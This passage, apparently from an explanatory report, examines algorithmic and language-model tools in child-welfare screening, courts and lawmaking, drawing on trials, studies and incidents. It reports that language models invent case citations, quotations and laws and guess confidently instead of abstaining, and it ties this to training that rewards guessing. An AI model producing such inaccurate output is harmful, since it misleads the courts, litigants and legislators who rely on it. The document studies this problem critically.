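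The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates the chance that the county will take the child into foster care within two years. A score of 1 means a chance of less than 0.5%, 15 means 14% and 20 means 48%. The score relies mainly on the household's past contact with child-protection services and uses nothing from the new report. Its AUC is 0.76, a little above the range for bail scores.

From November 2020 to March 2022, the trial randomly assigned households to have their scores shown or hidden, and a household kept its assignment if somebody reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams heard the full allegation before they could look up the score. Managers encouraged them to look it up but did not require it, and nobody faced consequences for ignoring the tool. The teams' notes mention the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

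#### What happened to the children

Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. Where teams had access to the score, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to 13. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, which is slightly above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

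An index that combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which meets the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the county took into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those it didn't. The researchers had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not this way of combining them. A simpler count of visits fell by 13%, which doesn't meet the standard (p = 0.100). The researchers found no clear change in how many children the county took into care or how often people reported children again.

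All six kinds of visit became less common, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the six overlap. This is good evidence that the score helped, but another trial could easily find a much smaller effect. An evaluation of a similar tool at another agency was too small to measure effects on children.

#### Teams that didn't follow the score

Teams with the score seem to have been better at choosing which families to investigate among those with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. Investigators, who normally didn't know the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards.

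Suppose two families score 18. An investigator visited the first last month, and the new report repeats an old complaint. The second has a new adult in the house and a child with a bruise. The team can't tell from the scores which family to visit, but having them can shorten the time it spends in the meeting piecing together each family's history.

The teams' notes fit this explanation, because they mentioned siblings, custody and whether a concern was new more often when the teams had the score. The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

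Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that the score merely reminded workers to think about family history, and that any number would have had the same effect. But for 11% of the children assigned to have their scores shown, workers tried to look up the score and could not see it because the tool was temporarily unavailable. Those children did about as well as the ones whose scores were hidden, which suggests that seeing a score mattered.

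#### Black children

Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children at similar risk, but with it they investigated both groups at about the same rate. This result is uncertain because only 170 children in the trial were Black, under 4% of the total, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed, but those changes could be due to chance.

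### Would the score have done better alone?

The county could not lawfully let the score decide by itself. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, for example, even if the family has no history and a low score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They used the children whose teams had no score, and divided them into four groups:

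1. Where the team investigated and the score would have too, the outcome is known.
2. Where neither would have investigated, it is also known.
3. Where only the team investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without a visit.
4. Where only the score would have investigated, they tried a range of guesses about how much a visit would have helped.

The third assumption favours the score alone, because it treats every visit the score would have skipped as useless. Still, under realistic guesses about the benefit of a visit, teams with the score did slightly better than the score alone. The difference was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that human judgement did no measurable harm and may have helped. The score alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children without reducing harm to them any further.

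A less drastic rule would require teams to investigate every child with a very high score. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, the harm index was later almost 0.6 standard deviations above average if teams lacked the score, and about 0.1 above if they had it. Teams with the score were apparently already investigating most of the children whom a compulsory rule might have protected.

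These estimates apply to one narrow tool. A system that could also read the allegation might do much better without social workers, and they would then have less to add.

### What may make review work

The Colorado teams worked under conditions that many reviewers lack. All the teams had the same conditions, so the trial cannot show which conditions mattered.

| Condition | What the Colorado teams had | Evidence on its separate effect |
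|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The new allegation, which the score ignored | None from the trial |
| Time | Discussions that could run past 15 minutes | None, because nobody set the time at random |
| Team discussion | About five people who had to agree | Weak: larger teams were fairer in some respects, but their size was not random |
| Knowledge of the tool | Training on what went into the score | Mixed: experiments have varied displays and explanations, mostly with amateurs |
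| Freedom to disagree | No penalty for ignoring the score | None: the compulsory rule was only modelled |

Whether people have information that the algorithm lacks seems to matter most. In the first bail experiment, participants saw only the five facts that the score used, plus the defendant's race and sex. They had almost no good reason to depart from the score, and they usually made their predictions worse when they did. The social workers did have extra information, because they knew what the caller had just said. Grimon and Mills cite other research suggesting that people and software work best together when the people are better at the task than the software and know where they are better.

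But independent information is not enough. The Dane County commissioner could hear from lawyers about things the PSA left out, and the PSA still didn't improve his results. He had only a few minutes for each case and decided alone. Randomly assigning reports to either a single worker or a team, and giving both the score, would be a fairly easy way to test whether deciding alone matters.

Researchers have tested explanations more than any other condition, and the results are disappointing. Daish and colleagues describe one earlier experiment in which explanations made people's decisions less accurate, and another in which people accepted more of the AI's advice without becoming more accurate. The Colorado workers never saw an explanation of an individual score, but they knew in general terms what the score measured and left out, which may be more useful when deciding whether to overrule it.

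### A trial for language-model drafts

None of these experiments tested people who review text. An official can compare a score with her own impression of a case, but when an AI system drafts a decision, it has already selected the facts and arranged them into an argument. If the draft leaves out a doctor's letter, she can't learn that from the draft alone. She may therefore miss more errors in a draft than in a score, or she may catch more because she can check each statement against the file.

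An agency that handles benefit appeals could find out as follows:

1. It takes closed appeals that experts have rechecked, and has a language model draft a decision for each.
2. Experts correct the drafts, then put one known error into every twentieth draft, such as a wrong date, a missing letter or a quotation that isn't in the file.
3. The agency mixes these appeals into the normal queue and stops the resulting letters from going out, so no claimant suffers from a planted error.
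4. It assigns officials at random to one of three groups. The first decides without a draft, the second reviews the draft, and the third writes down a provisional decision before opening it.
5. Experts who don't know which group a decision came from judge all the results, along with the drafts that nobody reviewed.

The agency would record how many planted errors each group of reviewers caught, how many good passages they made worse and how long they took. The unreviewed drafts would provide the machine-only comparison that was missing in Colorado. The third group would show whether forming an opinion first helps people notice what a draft has left out.

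Errors have to be rare, because reviewers who find one in every other draft will stay more alert than they would at work. That makes the trial larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 70% of errors and catching 80%, each group of reviewers needs about 290 planted errors, which means 5,800 drafts at one error per 20 drafts. Fifty officials each reading ten drafts a day would finish those in about 12 working days. In practice the trial would need more officials, because some people are much more careful than others. Running it for several months would also show whether officials check less carefully after reading hundreds of sound drafts.

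## Can language models research and decide cases reliably?

Many American judges already use language models to look up the law or draft orders, so their staff now have to check machine-written text for errors. In 2025 two federal judges issued orders containing invented material that nobody in their chambers had caught. Models still cite cases that do not exist, even when they can search a legal database. But when researchers supply the facts and the relevant law, the best models apply that law more consistently than federal judges do, although the researchers who found this still doubt that AI is the better judge.

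### How a model invents a citation

An American case citation has a fixed form: the names of the two sides, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page number, a court and a year. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next, and its training text contains so many citations that it can complete this form for almost any legal point. The details of famous cases appear so often in that text that the model usually predicts them correctly. For an obscure case, or a point that no case supports, it may predict a plausible name followed by numbers from another case. A reference to a case, law or quotation that does not exist is called a *fabricated citation*.

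Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". There is a case on page 348 of that volume, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

A model could instead answer that it has found no suitable case. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites an explanation by Kalai and colleagues of why models seldom do: training and testing reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and takes away c points for a wrong one, while "I don't know" scores nothing. If a guess has a probability p of being right, then on average

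score for guessing = p − c × (1 − p)

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a blank, and takes away c points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is greater than c / (1 + c). Many tests take nothing away for wrong answers, so c is zero and even a wild guess raises the expected score. If a wrong answer lost nine points, a model would do better to leave the question blank unless it was more than 90% sure. A lawyer might well want that penalty, since a false citation does far more harm than a missing one.

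Demir tested how readily six language models guess. Each of 5,314 questions contained a passage in which an American court cites a case, and the models had to choose which of several short statements described what that case had decided. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none". The models still picked a statement in 38% to 86% of these. Most of the six were small, cheap models set to do little reasoning, and the strongest models might guess less.

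Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong statement in only 30% of the questions that had no correct option. But it also answered "none" to 26% of the questions that did have one, compared with under 8% for each of the language models. Demir found that accepting the best language model's answer only when a model like Jev agreed with it halved the number of wrong citations, though a person would have to look up the answer whenever the two disagreed.

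### How often it happens

In the newest study of how often ChatGPT fabricates citations over time, Liu and colleagues gave eight ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. This fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The study did not test OpenAI's stronger GPT-6 models, which have since been released.

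If each citation had a 6.57% chance of being fabricated, independently of the others, a document with 20 citations would have a 74% chance of containing at least one fabrication. At a rate of 1.23%, the chance would be 22%. Newer models also put more citations in each document and choose less famous cases, which take longer to check.

Figures like these depend on a complete list of real cases to check against. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes checking the same machine-written text against two versions of a national legal registry, built ten weeks apart. With the fuller version, the apparent fabrication rate fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%, because most of the references that had seemed invented were real but missing from the first version. Liu and colleagues' results are probably less prone to this error, since they used Westlaw, a large commercial database, as well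 as a free one. But their count leaves out real cases that a model cited for something the court never said.

That kind of error is common in court. According to Demir, one public tracker had listed 2,203 court matters involving AI fabrications by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the matters, or 42%, someone had cited a real source for a point it does not support. Someone has to read the source to catch this, because checking that it exists is not enough.

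### What searching a database fixes

Legal research companies try to prevent fabrication with *retrieval*. The software searches a legal database for passages relevant to the question, then gives them to the model along with the question. The model can copy a citation from these passages instead of generating one from patterns learned in training.

Language models seem to make fewer false references when the prompt includes the text of the relevant law. This was true of every model tested in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), where 66.9% of the models' references to past cases were false, compared with 14.8% of their references to laws.

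Even with retrieval, the search may miss the leading case or return one that a higher court has since overruled. The model may also attribute to the court an argument that it rejected. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may answer anyway, as the models in Demir's test did when no option was right.

The best-known error rates are for an older generation of tools. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial research products, including some that their makers had advertised as free of fabrications, and found false or misleading answers to 17% to 33% of questions. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reports that earlier general-purpose chatbots had done worse, at 58% to 82%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes the lower range, but neither range should be taken as the error rate of current products.

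In a more recent trial, experienced public defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, and found problems in 66% of the answers, according to *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026). The problems included missed legal nuance as well as false references, so the share of answers with fabrications was lower than 66%.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products with a group of lawyers on 200 questions about American law. The lawyers' answers were 71% accurate and the products' 79% to 81%, according to the legal website Xira. ChatGPT, at 80%, did about as well as the specialised legal products. A lawyer who asks a model for a quick answer may therefore be better informed than one who looks it up alone. But a correct answer can still come with a false citation, and a court needs the citation to check the answer.

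### Software that checks citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could catch the errors. They planted false citations in excerpts from real legal briefs and added examples that models had produced. GPT-5, with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, but only about 41% of its flags were right. The second figure is calculated from its F1 score of 55.0%, which is the harmonic mean of those two percentages.

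GPT-5 caught only about half of the wrong page references, partly because it could not always access page numbers in commercial databases. Since most real documents contain fewer errors than this test did, an even larger share of its flags would be false alarms. But a clerk can rule out a false alarm in a few minutes with a database, while a missed fabrication can delay the parties by a year. The tool also found genuine errors in briefs that lawyers filed before language models were in use.

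### Invented material in two court orders

In June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a case involving the company CorMedix, and in July Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law. Both judges soon withdrew their decisions after litigants found that they contained made-up quotations, misstated case outcomes and allegations nobody had made, according to the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine.

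The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* quotes the letters in which the judges explained themselves. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on Neals's opinion without telling anyone, although the judge's chambers and the intern's school both prohibited this use. If staff assume that everyone is obeying a ban, it gives them no reason to look for AI errors.

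Wingate's order did more damage. The law in question restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, describes what the order contained. Every item would have been easy to check:

| What the order contained | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case | The list of parties |
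| Four quotations that do not appear in the law | A word search of the law |
| Declarations from four people who do not appear in the record | The court's own file |
| A claim, with no evidence, that three institutions had cancelled programmes | The court's own file |
| A case that does not exist | A search of a case-law database |

Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to gather public information about the case. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking tools. This early draft reached the public docket without any of this review.

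The state pointed out errors two days later. The court took the order down and replaced it, without explanation, with a corrected version backdated to 20 July. The new version still cited the nonexistent case *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, and the news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that month. A skipped review may explain the first order, but it does not explain the second well, because the court by then knew that the first was full of errors.

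The court also called the errors "clerical" and refused the state's request to put the original back on the record. The appeals judges could read it only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

On 22 October 2026 the 5th Circuit Court of Appeals vacated the injunction Wingate later issued against the law and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case. The court called his orders "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications", according to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. It also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, so it might have vacated the injunction even if the clerk had not used AI.

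Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues. The teachers, students and organisations who sued lost their injunction partly because of errors the court had made 15 months earlier. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana told the ABA Journal that when judges make such mistakes, "it becomes the law", whereas lawyers who make them get sanctioned.

### How judges use AI now

More than 60% of the 112 federal judges who answered a Northwestern University survey in December 2025 had used at least one AI tool in their work. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by document review at 15.5% (Lebovits, 2026, *AI and the Courts*). Judges who answer a survey about AI may not be typical of federal judges as a whole.

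Some uses are easier to check than others. Schlegel has AI search long case records and summarise testimony, with references to where each statement appears in the record. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, uses it to build timelines, suggest questions for lawyers and write first drafts of some orders. She and her clerks also use AI to check orders for citations to nonexistent cases before sending them out. In a case described by the University of Chicago Law School, an appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge disclosed this, and the answer did not affect the result.

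Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, has tried to measure how much time AI could save. After writing a 130-page ruling in the ordinary way and releasing it, he gave an AI tool the public documents from the case and had it draft the findings of fact. He told Bloomberg Government that with such tools the parties could have had a checked ruling in two months instead of ten (*Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, 2025).

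This is a promising result, but the two months is Rodriguez's estimate from one case. He had also decided the case before he read the AI's draft, so he would have noticed a wrong or missing finding at once. A judge who starts from the draft has no findings of her own to compare it with.

Rodriguez requires his staff to get his approval for any new AI tool and to check all its output against Westlaw or Lexis, another commercial database. If Wingate's clerk had done such a check, it would probably have revealed the nonexistent case.

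### What courts tell judges to do

The body that administers the US federal courts issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025, the same month as Wingate's order. It declined to give Bloomberg Government a copy, but its director described the guidance in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. The guidance cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI and advises extreme caution in using it on novel legal questions. It also recommends that judges independently verify everything AI produces, and reminds them that they are responsible for the result.

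New York's state courts have stricter rules. Under an October 2025 policy, judges and staff must complete training before they use generative AI, may use only approved tools, and may not put confidential information into public tools. Lebovits, a New York judge, reports that the courts removed ChatGPT from the approved list and blocked it on court devices. Microsoft's Copilot Chat remains available. Approving a tool protects confidential information better than it prevents fabrication, since an approved model can still invent a case.

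Courts outside the United States have the same problem. *The Risks of Hallucinations and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes how French courts have begun to criticise false references in parties' filings. It lists three kinds: no case has the number given, the court did not issue the ruling on the date given, or the ruling has nothing to do with the argument. The French rulings concern litigants, but a clerk could check a judge's draft for the same three errors.

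All of this guidance depends on someone checking. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that judges who delegate much of their work to clerks will do so. It advises anyone who loses a case to check the decision for invented citations, since that is cheaper than an appeal.

### The war crimes appeal

It is much harder to tell whether a decision is wrong than whether a citation is wrong, which is usually easy to check by looking it up. To test how a model decides cases, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 federal judges and 91 law students.

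The case was an appeal by a military leader convicted of helping another army to commit war crimes. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. The experiment varied two things:

- **Precedent.** Some participants read an earlier ruling that such proof was unnecessary, which supported the conviction. Others read a ruling that it was necessary, which supported reversing it.
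- **Sympathy.** The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or one who publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

When the precedent supported the conviction, these shares upheld it:

| | GPT-4o | Law students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 96% | 92% | 100% |

The defendant's character seems to have strongly affected the judges' decisions but barely affected those of GPT-4o or the students. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. In three of the 31 cases, the judge's reasons supported the opposite result, which never happened with GPT-4o.

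The experiment has some weaknesses. Only a few judges saw each version, and they had about an hour. GPT-4o could not process the longest documents, so it worked from summaries. The judges were also free not to follow the precedent, so a departure from it was not necessarily a mistake. GPT-4o sometimes departed from it too, and tended to uphold the conviction even when the precedent supported overturning it.

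Posner and Saran tried to get GPT-4o to decide more like the judges had. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it acknowledged the defendant's good deeds but dismissed them as irrelevant. When they told it to adopt legal realism, the view that judges do and sometimes should look beyond formal rules, it still upheld the conviction, giving policy reasons.

They suspect that the model has learned how judges say they decide. Its training text includes many opinions in which judges justify results by legal rules, and very few in which a judge admits to feeling sorry for someone.

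### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Because war crimes appeals are unusual, Posner and Saran also tested a routine problem. A driver and passenger lived in one state and crashed in another, and the passenger was badly hurt. Her pain, disfigurement and other non-financial losses came to $750,000. Nebraska law allowed her the full amount, but Kansas law capped it at $250,000. The court had to decide which state's law applied.

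In an experiment, Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a dispute over an accident. The answer depended on where the court sat. Wyoming has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which the court picks the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived.

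Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, ran GPT-5 on the same materials 200 times, then tried other models. This is how often each gave the answer that the designers considered correct:

| | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
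| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived. That was the correct law in South Dakota but not in Wyoming, so a Wyoming court that followed it would have decided every such case wrongly.

OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5, but this test can't show whether they judge any better, because GPT-5 already scored 100%.

### Why Posner and Saran don't call AI the better judge

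One reason is that some of the judges' answers counted as errors may not be wrong. Posner and Saran read the South Dakota standard as allowing other answers. One judge applied Kansas law because the accident, the rental contract and the medical treatment were all in Kansas, which is a defensible reading.

The results for the two states support this. If each version of the case counts equally, the judges gave the expected answer about 77% of the time in Wyoming and 45% in South Dakota. Much of the gap between GPT-5 and the judges therefore comes from South Dakota, where it is less clear that the judges were wrong. But even in Wyoming, the judges missed the expected answer about 23% of the time. Posner and Saran think some judges got the facts wrong, for instance by mistaking where the passenger lived, and no theory of judging justifies such errors.

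Posner and Saran also suggest that judges sometimes departed from the law to avoid an injustice. Only 31% of the judges applied the cap, although it was the expected answer in 46% of their cases. They avoided it more often in South Dakota, where the vaguer standard made it easier to avoid. Whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic made no significant difference, so the judges may have objected to the cap itself. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part.

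A formalist, who thinks judges should apply the law as written, would reply that the legislature set the cap and the judges had no right to avoid it. A realist would say that such departures keep the law tolerable and help it develop. The experiments cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about what counts as a good decision.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran rely most on an argument from Posner's lecture, that AI decides cases much as law students do and few people would want students as judges. This argument seems weaker than they suggest. Students could be better than judges at following precedent and worse at nearly everything else a judge does, and the same could be true of a model.

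Both experiments also leave out much of what judges do. The researchers supplied the facts and all the relevant law, so they did not test whether GPT-5 would cite a case that did not exist or believe a lying witness. Volokh proposes that independent experts compare opinions without knowing who wrote them, but neither experiment did this. The judges also had no clerks or colleagues to help them.

Posner and Saran suggest only that AI might decide low-stakes disputes where people agree that a rule should apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing its decisions. They compare this to how courts already review government agencies' decisions.

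### Law or justice, depending on the instruction

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the conflict between rules and fairness more directly. In six experiments where applying the rule could lead to an unjust result, they compared about 50,000 decisions made by three language models, members of the public, and legal professionals, including judges.

People balanced law and justice, but GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents changed little. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

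One sentence in the instructions could therefore change the outcome of thousands of cases. Suppose a tenant pays her rent a day late because her bank's system failed, and her lease allows eviction for any late payment. A model given the first instruction would probably rule for eviction, while one given the second would probably let her stay. The person who wrote the instruction would in effect have decided her case and all similar cases without reading them.

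The models also varied much less than people did from one decision to the next. Katz and Zamir count this as a virtue, with some reservations. But models may not be this consistent on every legal question. Posner and Saran cite an earlier experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 often gave different answers when asked about the same dispute more than once. Some models changed their answers on up to half of the questions, even at the setting meant to keep their answers constant.

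### Different models, different law

Two models may each be consistent and still disagree with each other. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether to break a contract. Suppose a factory has agreed to sell a machine for $10,000, and a second buyer then offers $15,000. If the first buyer would lose $2,000, the factory could sell the machine to the second buyer instead, compensate the first, and still gain $3,000. Some legal scholars see nothing wrong with this, while others think a contract is a promise that people should keep.

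On the same facts, GPT-5 advised breaching the contract 100% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. The models had all correctly worked out when a breach would be profitable, so calculation errors don't explain the difference. Telling the models to act as the client's lawyer did not bring them into agreement. It made Claude Opus 4.1 about 24 percentage points more likely to advise a breach and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less likely.

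Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, and the models were advising a client rather than deciding a case. Newer versions may also give different answers. But a gap of 96 percentage points is wider than the 83-point gap between the Miami asylum judges who granted 5% and 88% of similar applications. If two courts relied on different models for a question like this, the result could depend on which product each court had bought.

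Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose which model and instructions they used, and that they put important questions to several models. A judge's clerk could do the same. When the models disagree, the judge at least learns that the question is open, which she would not have learned from a single confident draft.

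## Who is responsible for laws drafted with AI?

A mistake in a law affects everyone the law covers, not just the people in one court case. In a democracy, legislators answer to voters for the laws they vote for, whoever drafted the text. Staff, government lawyers and lobbyists were drafting much of that text long before language models existed, so legislators already depended on other people to tell them what they were voting for.

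### What AI does at each step

Legislators use language models for research before anyone drafts a bill. Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, used them to compare how states protect the data they hold, which led her to a California law that she used as the basis for her own bill (McQue, *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*). The Library of Congress wants an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform, partly to help Congress's researchers analyse legislative data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

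The first enacted law known to have been drafted with AI is a 2023 ordinance on water meters in Porto Alegre, Brazil, which the council passed unanimously. Schneier and a co-author approve of using ChatGPT this way, but think the councillor who proposed the ordinance should have disclosed its use before the vote. The Economist (2026) reports that 44% of American state legislative staff used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20% in 2024, though these figures cover all uses, not just drafting.

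Somebody then has to check how the draft fits with existing law. Bills often amend older laws, for instance by replacing a phrase in one section. Staff in the US House can use software called the Comparative Print Suite to see how the amended law would read. If the software can't find the text that the bill is supposed to change, it returns an error, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (2026).

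The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, has a more ambitious tool called the Byrd Bot. It drafts text to comply with the Senate's Byrd Rule, which bars provisions unrelated to the budget from certain bills that need only a simple majority. The group used it for a plan containing $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026).

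Governments can use AI to sort public comments during consultations, as Britain does, and members of the public can use it to write them. American agencies must consider the comments they receive on proposed regulations. The law professor Ryan Calo told McQue that a flood of AI-written comments could bury those from people a regulation would affect.

AI also helps people follow debates. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) describes a bot that a congressional aide built to track what is happening on the House floor. State legislators and lobbyists use AI transcripts of hearings to keep up with hundreds of bills.

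Members still cast their own votes, but AI can influence how they vote. Priestley uses it to summarize long bills in a few sentences for colleagues whose support she wants. She has another person check her AI-assisted work, but a colleague who reads only the summary relies on the model to include what matters.

### The lawyers who repair the drafts

The US House has an Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into draft bills. In August 2026 Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were increasingly using Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills themselves. It had interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office.

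*AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office spends more time fixing AI drafts than it would spend writing the same bills from scratch. The claim comes from one unnamed person who has advised the office on the technology. Several other outlets repeated it, but they all relied on Politico, so the evidence is still one anonymous remark. The claim is plausible, because a lawyer repairing a draft has to work out what the member wanted as well as what the model wrote. The office could check this by recording how long its lawyers spend on each kind of draft.

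In June 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna published a summary of an amendment that still contained the words "Claude responded:", according to *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel* (Staunstrup, 2026). Luna wrote in a post that her staff had used AI to correct a draft. Gizmodo's *'It's Absolutely Terrifying': AI Is Reportedly Slopping Up the Bills in Congress* reports that a later post replaced it and said the chatbot was used only for the summary, so Claude may not have written any of the amendment.

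#### Is AI behind the workload?

Warren Burke, who runs the office, told Congress in March 2026 that it was preparing for AI to add to its work. In April 2025, he testified that requests to the office in the first 60 days of the current Congress were up 72% from two years earlier, from 3,271 to 5,623. Gizmodo and Staunstrup both report that 72% as the increase for 2025, but requests may have risen more slowly after the first 60 days.

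The longer rise in the number of bills introduced in Congress also began before ChatGPT. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025) shows that members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–16 Congress and 9,709 in the 2021–22 Congress, an increase of 49%. ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of that period.

AI could still make each request take longer, which a count of requests would not show. The office has hired more lawyers to cope with demand and now has 78, but Stan reports that 58% of them have less than ten years' service. A lawyer new to health law may be less likely to notice that a fluent draft has left something out.

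House staff may also be unsure what they are allowed to do. One aide who relies heavily on Claude told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he didn't know all the rules.

### One wrong definition

Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, told Politico that AI drafts sometimes make a small error with large effects by defining "state" to mean only the 50 states.

Suppose a law provides $500 million for rural and urban clinics and requires the health department to divide the money among "the States". If the law defines a state as one of the 50, Washington, D.C. and tribal nations get nothing. The department has to follow that definition, so Congress would have to amend the law to include them.

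A reviewer could easily miss the error, because there are 50 states and so the definition looks right. Software that checks citations would find nothing wrong either. To catch the error, somebody has to ask who else was supposed to get the money.

Ballou also thinks AI cannot determine whether money should take the form of a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. For someone who pays tax at 22%, a $1,000 deduction saves $220 and a $1,000 credit saves $1,000. Someone who earns too little to owe tax would gain nothing from the deduction but could still receive a grant. A member who asks a chatbot for "$1,000 of tax help for carers" may not realise that the form of the help determines which carers benefit.

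People make such mistakes too. Schneier and his co-author point out that a single typo in the 900-page Affordable Care Act, the American health reform, nearly brought the law down before the Supreme Court excused the error in 2015. That dispute was also about the word "State". The law offered subsidies for insurance bought through an exchange "established by the State", but many states had left the federal government to set one up.

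### The European Parliament's missing laws

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* that officials at the European Parliament are worried about a sharp rise in amendments written with AI, some of which refer to laws that do not exist. AI models invent laws much as they invent court cases.

Disproving bad legal advice can take much longer than looking up a law. Alessandro Chiocchetti, secretary-general of the European Parliament, described a member who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool. The Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong.

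On 4 November 2026 the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told members that they remain responsible for every decision. She said that using AI to draft an amendment cannot replace a real debate with colleagues. She also wants the Parliament to tell people when it has used AI, so that voters can hold lawmakers to account.

Since 2024, staff have had to label work they produced with AI, but members don't have to disclose that AI helped them write an amendment, a question or a speech. Members arguably need no such rule because they are responsible for their amendments whoever wrote them. With a label, however, colleagues would at least know to look up the laws that an amendment cites.

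*European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in early November the Parliament's administration was still preparing guidelines on AI use. These would ask everyone to be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools and check all work before it goes out. Making them binding on members may require changing the Parliament's rules of procedure, which would have to go through its constitutional affairs committee.

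The Parliament could also require every amendment to include a link to each law it cites. This would expose citations of nonexistent laws without anyone having to determine who used AI.

### Transport rules from Gemini

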